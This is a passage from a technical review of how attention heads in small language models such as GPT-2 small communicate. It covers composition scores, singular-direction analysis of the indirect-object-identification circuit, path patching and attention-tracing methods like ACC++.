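Merullo and colleagues also report that they recovered almost the full IOI circuit from the weights. They took component 7.9.6 and scored every earlier head for how strongly it writes to that component and every later head for how strongly it reads from it. The heads already known to belong to the circuit stand out more clearly in these scores than in scores computed with the whole of head 7.9.

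The search began with a component of a head that earlier work had already identified, and the correct heads were already marked on the plots, so this was not a blind discovery. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies heavily on what researchers already knew about GPT-2 small. They judge the improvement "qualitatively". A stricter test would fix a cut-off in advance and count how many heads above it belong to the circuit and how many don't.

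The number of comparisons is also a problem in a blind search. Scoring 64 components for each of 9,504 pairs gives 608,256 scores for each kind of composition, and splitting the reading head as well gives about 39 million. We would expect chance to produce fewer than one component five standard deviations above average if each reading head had 64 equal channels and random directions, but about 80 if each had a single dominant channel.

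This problem affects the result for 8.6.2 less, because the four S-inhibition heads have only 256 components. Even if 9.9 had a single dominant channel, the chance of finding an outlier of that size among those components would be about 3.5%. An outlier found by searching the whole model would need much stronger evidence.

Results can be uncertain when composition scores are used to search for new connections. Merullo and colleagues searched for connections to head 9.9 by comparing the highest-scoring component of every head in earlier layers. Component 8.3.0 ranked first, above every component of the S-inhibition heads, although it is not in the IOI circuit. Deleting this component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

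The connection may serve another purpose, so that doesn't make 8.3.0 a false positive. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would suit the current context. For example, it attends to an earlier "pork" much more after "eating" than after "drinking". In tests with several verbs, its attention to a suitable noun averaged about 35%, compared with 5% for an unsuitable one. When Merullo and colleagues added a large negative multiple of the component's output direction to the stream, 9.9's attention to the tokens that 8.3 attends to rose from 9% to 12% on average. But the effect varied across examples, and they don't settle what the head does.

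The researchers found a similar channel in Pythia-160m, another small language model. Using path patching, they identified one inhibition head, 6.6, which affects a mover head, 9.5, mainly through a single component. Low-rank channels therefore also occur outside GPT-2 small, but in both models the researchers knew which heads to look at before they examined the components.

### No single channel for K-composition

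The method did not work for the induction circuit. Merullo and colleagues scored the components of head 4.11, the previous-token head, against head 5.5, the induction head, and found no large outlier. They don't explain why, but the task suggests a reason.

The induction head has to match each current token with its own earlier copy. Telling thousands of tokens apart takes many directions, so the signal from the previous-token head should be spread over many components. If one direction carried the whole connection, the K-composition term in the attention score would be a product of two numbers, one depending only on the current token and the other only on the token that the previous-token head copied. For every current token with a positive number, the term would then be largest for the same copied token. The inhibition signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, so a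 positive or negative value along one direction is enough.

A measure that adds up many directions should then suit K-composition better than a search for one outlier. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports this view. It tests all 28,512 combinations of a head pair and a type of composition in GPT-2, correcting for the number of comparisons so that only about 5% of the connections it accepts should be false. It accepts 1,051 connections. For all five induction heads in the resulting graph, head 4.11 ranks first among the heads that write to their keys. The connection from 4.11 to the induction heads is thus clear when whole heads are compared, even though no single component of 4.11 stands out for 5.5.

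### Whether singular directions match features

Component scores are easiest to interpret if each component corresponds to something the model represents, such as "this token is a repeat". Researchers call this a feature and usually model it as a direction in the residual stream. The SVD's components may not correspond to features, because it finds perpendicular directions ordered by gain, whether or not the model's features are perpendicular.

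Suppose a head writes two features with equal strength, along directions f1 and f2 at an angle of 60 degrees, and reads them from two perpendicular input directions. The SVD returns output directions along f1 + f2 and f1 − f2, neither of which is a feature. A later head that reads only f1 scores 0.87 with one component and 0.50 with the other, so a single connection looks like two. The SVD would also fail to identify the features if f1 and f2 were perpendicular, because their equal strengths would leave the individual directions undetermined.

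The duplicate-token channel may be such a case. Merullo and colleagues controlled which name the model avoided by changing components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 together, moving diagonally in their plane. The two components might carry two signals or split one signal that lies between them.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives evidence that singular directions are useful units. The method attaches a mask between 0 and 1 to every singular direction in the attention heads and MLPs, then trains the masks to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On IOI and two other tasks, a small set of directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely. The paper also reports that a single name mover head contains several overlapping functions on different directions.

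This shows that a few singular directions are sufficient for these tasks. It is harder to establish whether they are the model's own units, because an equally small selection from another set of axes might also work. One way to test this would be to train the same masks on randomly rotated directions within each head. Ahmad and colleagues also say that some directions "remain challenging to interpret fully". Because they add the biases to each matrix before computing the SVD, their directions may differ from those that Merullo and colleagues score.

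Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine when such a match should occur. They train a toy model whose features are visible. The model must represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, while an attention head learns to attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. After training, the head's QK matrix has one large gain, and its singular directions line up with those two features. The match also held for most features of interest in a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect.

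They also prove a result about a head that detects one pair of features. Let x be the feature in the query token, and let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that can occur there. After training, the QK matrix has a single channel, and its direction on the query side is proportional to

(X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x

The same holds on the key side. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, X Xᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular direction is exactly x. Otherwise, the inverse of X Xᵀ turns the singular direction away from x, which reduces interference from the other features. The direction is still close to x if the features overlap only a little.

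Several features can each match a different singular direction only if the features are nearly perpendicular to one another, because singular directions always are. In the toy model, training made the important features perpendicular to the others. Training may do the same in real models for the features that a head relies on, and Franco and colleagues report indirect evidence for this in GPT-2 and Pythia. They allow that a feature may also occupy a small subspace spanned by several singular directions. A search for one outlier could then miss the feature, and scoring a group of components together would be better.

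Their analysis concerns QK matrices, but Merullo and colleagues split the writing head's OV matrix, where the theorem doesn't apply. The case for components such as 8.6.2 therefore depends mainly on the effects of deleting or replacing them.

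## Composition in the weights and composition in the running model

Deleting or replacing a component can show whether a connection affects what the model does. A composition score can't show this, because it leaves out most of what happens when the model runs. For K-composition, the writing head adds this term to the reading head's attention score for destination i and source j:

x_iᵀ W_QK′ o_j, where o_j = Σ_m A_jm W_OV x_m

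The composition score uses only the two weight matrices. In the running model, the size of the term also depends on the stream vectors x_i and x_m and on where the writing head attends. The term's effect on attention depends on the scores of all the other sources.

### High scores without an effect

A writing head may never produce the direction that the reading head is sensitive to. In an earlier example, the writing head had gain 3 along e1 and gain 1 along e2, while reader A had gain 3 on e1 and gain 1 on e3. Their composition score was 0.90, almost entirely because of e1. But the writing head writes along e1 only if its source vectors have a component along the matching input direction. If they never do on real text, all its output lies along e2, which reader A maps to zero, so reader A receives nothing from the writing head even though the score is still 0.90.

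Attention may also fail to move the information to the position where the later head reads it. In the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate-token head 3.0 marks the second "John" as a repeat, and S-inhibition head 7.9 reads that mark through its values. If "Peter" replaces the second "John", head 3.0 has no earlier "Peter" to attend to. The V-composition score between the two heads is the same for both sentences. Even when the mark is present, head 7.9 passes it on in proportion to its attention to that position.

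For Q- and K-composition, the softmax can cancel a change that the writing head makes to the attention scores. Suppose a destination has three sources with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after scaling, which gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the writing head adds 5 to all three scores, which it can do by writing the same vector at every source, the weights stay the same. If it adds 5 to only the first score, that source's weight rises to 0.997, and any further increase in the score can add at most 0.003. The composition score is the same in all these cases.

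The norm also discards the sign, and changing the sign can reverse what a connection does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe an example in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model whether the color of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The eigenvalues of the QK matrices are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. If a discordance head's QK matrix were exactly the negative of a concordance head's, the two would have identical Q- and K-composition scores with every earlier head, but one would help the model answer "Yes" and the other "No".

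### Effects without a high score

An MLP between two heads can relay a signal that the heads don't exchange directly. Suppose an earlier head writes only along e1 and a later head's keys use only e2, so their K-composition score is zero. If an MLP between them reads the component along e1 and adds its positive part to e2, the later head's attention still depends on the earlier head. Multiplying more matrices together wouldn't fully capture this route, because the MLP isn't linear.

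A relay of this kind contributes to the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to attend heavily to the first position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel) traces the sink to a learned query bias, the structure of the key weights and the way the first-layer MLP transforms the position embedding. The signal here comes from the embedding and not from a head, but the difficulty is the same, because multiplying the position embedding directly by a later head's key weights leaves out what the MLP did to it.

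Several heads can also have a large combined effect when each contributes little. Suppose ten sources have equal attention scores, so each gets a weight of 0.10. If one earlier head adds 1 to the score of one source, that source's weight rises to 0.23. If four earlier heads each add 1 to its score, the weight rises to 0.86. Each of the four could still have a composition score near chance level with the later head if the shared signal is a small part of what each one writes.

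Franco, Rohr and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026). Their example begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and continues with Jack giving a basketball to someone. At the "Kelly" position, four heads each add a signal that an automatic procedure labels "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a signal with the same label at the final "to", and name mover 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the signals at the two positions match. This is the joint term o_iᵀ W_QK′ o_j, which no score for a single writing head captures. The labels are less certain than the connections because a language model wrote them.

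### Path patching and path-specific ablation

The most direct way to measure a connection is to change it while the model runs, as in the path patching that revealed the IOI circuit. A test of direct K-composition takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and save what every component writes.
2. Run it on a contrast sentence that differs only in the information of interest, and save the writing head's output, õ_j.
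3. Return to the original sentence and recompute the reading head's keys with õ_j in place of o_j. Its queries and values and the inputs of all other heads in its layer stay as they were.
4. Let the rest of the model run, and measure the change in the reading head's attention and in the final prediction.

If x_j now stands for the whole stream vector, including o_j, the new key is W_K′(x_j − o_j + õ_j). In a model with layer normalisation, the experimenter must also decide whether to keep the original scale or recompute it. Path-specific ablation works the same way but removes o_j, or replaces it with an average, so it doesn't need a contrast sentence.

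These tests account for everything the composition score omits between the two heads, including the sign, the text and the softmax. They are slow when the experimenter doesn't know which connections to test. Testing all 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small on 100 sentences each would take about 2.9 million patched runs. Patching also usually requires a set of contrast sentences, and the result depends on how they differ from the originals.

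A small effect doesn't prove that a connection is unimportant, because later heads may compensate for the change. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change its behaviour on one prompt, but on fewer than half as many when they also froze the other heads' attention patterns. It helps to measure the reading head's attention as well as the final answer, since later layers can't alter an earlier head's attention.

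In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) used path-specific ablation on a two-layer model with one head per layer, no MLPs, no layer normalisation and an 8-dimensional residual stream. The task is a symbolic version of IOI in which the model is given two different names, then one of them again, and must produce the other. With six names and two possible orders, there are only 60 sequences.

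Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time:

| Input without the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | about 93.33% |
| Keys | about 26.67% |

If these are percentage points, the ablations made the model fail on 60, 56 and 16 of the 60 sequences. The second head therefore depends much more on the first layer's output for its queries and values than for its keys, although the same output was available to all three.

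The three drops add up to about 220%, so they aren't shares of the model's ability. They also reflect more than lost information. Choosing at random between the two names would be right half the time, but the model without Q-composition was almost never right. Removing part of the query gave the second head an input that never occurred in training, and the rest of the query consistently led to a wrong answer. Replacing the output with its average would have kept the part that is the same on every sequence, and might have produced a smaller drop.

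Composition scores would be little help in detecting composition in this model, because each head is as wide as the residual stream and can read and write in all 8 dimensions. Any two heads with equal gain in every direction would score exactly 1/√8 (about 0.354), however they were oriented. Adhikari found that a one-layer model with two heads solves the task perfectly, so a two-layer model could also solve it without composition, and only the ablation shows that this one relies on it.

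### Tracing a single attention decision

Path patching starts from a pair of heads that an experimenter suspects of interacting. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) starts from one case of attention, such as head 9.9 attending from "to" to "Mary", and works backwards to what caused it. Franco and Crovella noted that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write something into each later head's query or key subspace, so overlap alone doesn't identify the heads that matter. But the attention score for a given pair of tokens usually depended on 20 or fewer channels of the QK matrix, and often on just two or three.

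Franco and Crovella (2025) turn this observation into a general method in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. In their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

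The softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among its causes, so they replace it with a linear quantity, relative attention. Write s_ij for the attention score at destination i and source j, and n for the number of available sources. Relative attention is the score minus the average score of the other sources:

c_ij = s_ij − (1/(n−1)) Σ_{m≠j} s_im

A contribution that raises all the scores equally cancels out, as it does in the softmax. Relative attention is also positive whenever the source gets more than 1/n of the attention, because exp(s_ij) then exceeds the average of the exponentials, which is at least the exponential of the average score.

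The method has three steps:

1. Split the QK matrix into its channels, W_QK′ = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. Because relative attention is linear, it splits into the terms σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k) v_kᵀ(x_j − x̄), where x̄ is the average vector of the other sources. Keep the smallest set of channels whose terms reach the total. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the total is 6 and the first two channels are enough.
2. Within the subspace of those channels, split the stream vector into the outputs of the earlier components. Keep the smallest set of components whose contributions reach the total.
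3. Repeat the procedure for the heads found in this way, until no more attention remains to explain.

The result is a circuit for a single prompt, found with one run of the model and no contrast sentences. The Q- and K-composition scores use the same QK channels, but Franco and Crovella also account for how strongly the actual query and key vectors lie along each channel.

They tested the method on IOI and two other tasks, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma-2 2B. The subspaces were consistently small. The circuits matched published ones about as well as circuits from patching-based methods did. Changing the signals affected the models' performance but barely changed the residual stream's direction. The match is useful evidence that one run can recover what patching finds. However, the published circuits are incomplete, so a component found only in the new circuit isn't necessarily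 a mistake.

The method also found signals that control attention sinks. They are at the source token in GPT-2 small and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

Relative attention can be positive even when the head mostly attends elsewhere. With scores of 1, 3 and −5, the first source has a relative attention of 1 − (−1) = 2, but its attention weight is only 0.12. The low third score offsets the high second score in the average. Franco and colleagues say that this linear substitute led the original method to include unnecessary components.

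Their revised method, ACC++, works with the softmax itself. Each candidate signal is what one component writes along one channel. Let C_rm be the amount that candidate r adds to the score of source m, and let p_m(t) be the attention weights after multiplying all the scores by t. The credit for attention to source j is

credit_r = ∫₀¹ p_j(t) [C_rj − Σ_m p_m(t) C_rm] dt

The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to the chosen source with its average contribution to all sources, weighted by the attention each source receives. ACC++ removes candidates one at a time, starting with those with the most credit, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5/n for n sources, or 0.125 for 20 sources.

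The circuits for IOI became much smaller:

| Model | Nodes, original method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, original method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160m | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The two versions differ in how they define candidates and how they treat the softmax, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. A smaller circuit is also partly a result of the stopping rule, because ACC++ leaves out any remaining signals once the attention weight is below the threshold, even if they also increased the attention.

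Composition scores depend only on the weights, so they can't show the differences between prompts that appear when each prompt is traced separately. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fall into two groups according to which name comes first. Many signals are the same in both groups, but the signals arriving at head 9.9 point in partly opposite directions in the two groups.

ACC++ explains why a head attended to a token, which is narrower than explaining the model's answer. It can also identify an important signal written by an MLP, but not which earlier heads caused the MLP to write it, so it doesn't solve the relay problem.

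### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues also explain individual attention scores, but they use learned features instead of singular directions. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each stream vector from a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary. If feature f has activation a_f and direction f in the stream, the vector at each position is a sum of terms a_f f, plus a constant and a reconstruction error. Substituting these sums into the attention score gives a term for every pair of a destination feature f and a source feature g:

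a_f a_g fᵀ W_QK′ g

The constants and errors add further terms, and all the terms sum to the attention score. Sorting the terms by size shows which properties of the two tokens the head responded to. A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to carrying a feature from one position to another. It multiplies the two features' activations by the strength of their connection through the head's OV matrix and by the head's attention weight.

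In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, an induction problem, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The main heads that attend back to "Sally" respond to whether the token is a name and whether it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted names typical of aunts.

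Kamath and colleagues also looked at the heads that copied information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. These heads behave like previous-token heads here, but most of their attention score comes from matches between first-name features and features for a title before a name. Neither a composition score nor a label such as "previous-token head" would show this, although they left the effect of position for later work.

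In a longer example with "Aunt Mary Sue", the features for "Mary" match those for "the token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features match each other, but the cross terms between these two groups of features are weak. The match therefore needs at least two independent channels, which fits the earlier finding that no single component carries the K-composition in GPT-2 small's induction circuit.

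This detail requires training an additional set of networks, whose errors can hide part of the computation. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms kept them from fully tracing how the model computed that feature. The method explains attention scores before the softmax, but attention to one token may depend on why the head didn't attend to another. A researcher still has to look for such cases by hand.

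### Interference in virtual weights

Features also let researchers study connections across all texts, by multiplying the weights between every pair of features. The problem of unused connections becomes severe here because a model represents far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Their directions can't all be orthogonal, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of many others. Researchers call these connections interference when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single prompts to explaining the whole model.

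In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this distinction with a replacement model in which features replace the MLPs. The virtual weight V_st from source feature s to target feature t is the dot product of the direction s writes and the direction t reads. On a given prompt, the influence of s on t is V_st times the activation of s, so an inactive feature has no influence. V_st itself is the same whether or not s is active, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that never activate together across millions of tokens.

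Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

corrected weight = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large body of text. If two features have a virtual weight of 2 but are never active together, their corrected weight is 0. Suppose another pair has a virtual weight of 0.5, and the target has the same activation whenever it is active. If the source has activation 4 on half of the tokens where the target is active and 0 on the other half, the ratio of averages is 2 and the corrected weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

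The correction can also go wrong. If one feature suppresses another so well that the two are never active together, the corrected weight is 0 even though the connection matters. The corrected weight can also be large when the virtual weight is tiny, if the source is very active whenever the target is, so the corrected weights partly measure which features occur together.

Products of head matrices have the same problem, but it is harder to see. The product W_QK′ W_OV also includes overlaps that the model never uses on any text, and the norm combines used and unused overlaps into one number. Splitting a head into singular directions separates some of the overlaps but doesn't show which ones the model uses.

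A similar correction for heads would replace the squared norm of the product with the average of ‖W_QK′ W_OV x‖² over source vectors x from real text. This would remove directions that the writing head never produces, but it would still count key directions that no real query uses. Excluding those would require averaging (x_iᵀ W_QK′ W_OV x_m)² over real combinations of destination and source vectors. Either version would depend on the chosen texts and could give different results for novels and program code. The ordinary score requires no choice of texts because it treats all input directions as equally common.

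### From a score to an intervention

These methods work best in order of compute, from least to most. Composition scores come first because they cover every pair of heads without running the model on any text. A high score is a reason to examine a pair, especially if it is high compared with random rotations of the same two heads. A low score is a weaker reason to ignore a pair, and tracing a few prompts with ACC++ can add pairs that the scores missed.

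The next step is to find the direction that carries the signal. Component scores, like those that picked out 8.6.2, suggest candidates from the weights, and running the model shows whether the writing head produces them. The amount the head writes along a useful candidate should vary with the information that direction supposedly carries, because a direction written in the same amount at every source can't change where a later head attends through its keys.

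The last step is to remove that direction from only the input in question. For a unit direction b and K-composition, the experimenter replaces o_j with o_j − b bᵀ o_j in the reading head's keys and leaves its queries and values unchanged. This is more specific than deleting a component from the head's weights. For comparison, the experimenter removes a random direction of the head's output, scaled to make an equally large change.

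If the reading head's attention changes but the model's answer doesn't, later heads may be compensating, or the connection may not matter for this task. If removing the writing head's whole output changes the answer but cutting the direct connection has no effect, the signal probably takes another route. Patching the MLPs and heads in between can find that route.
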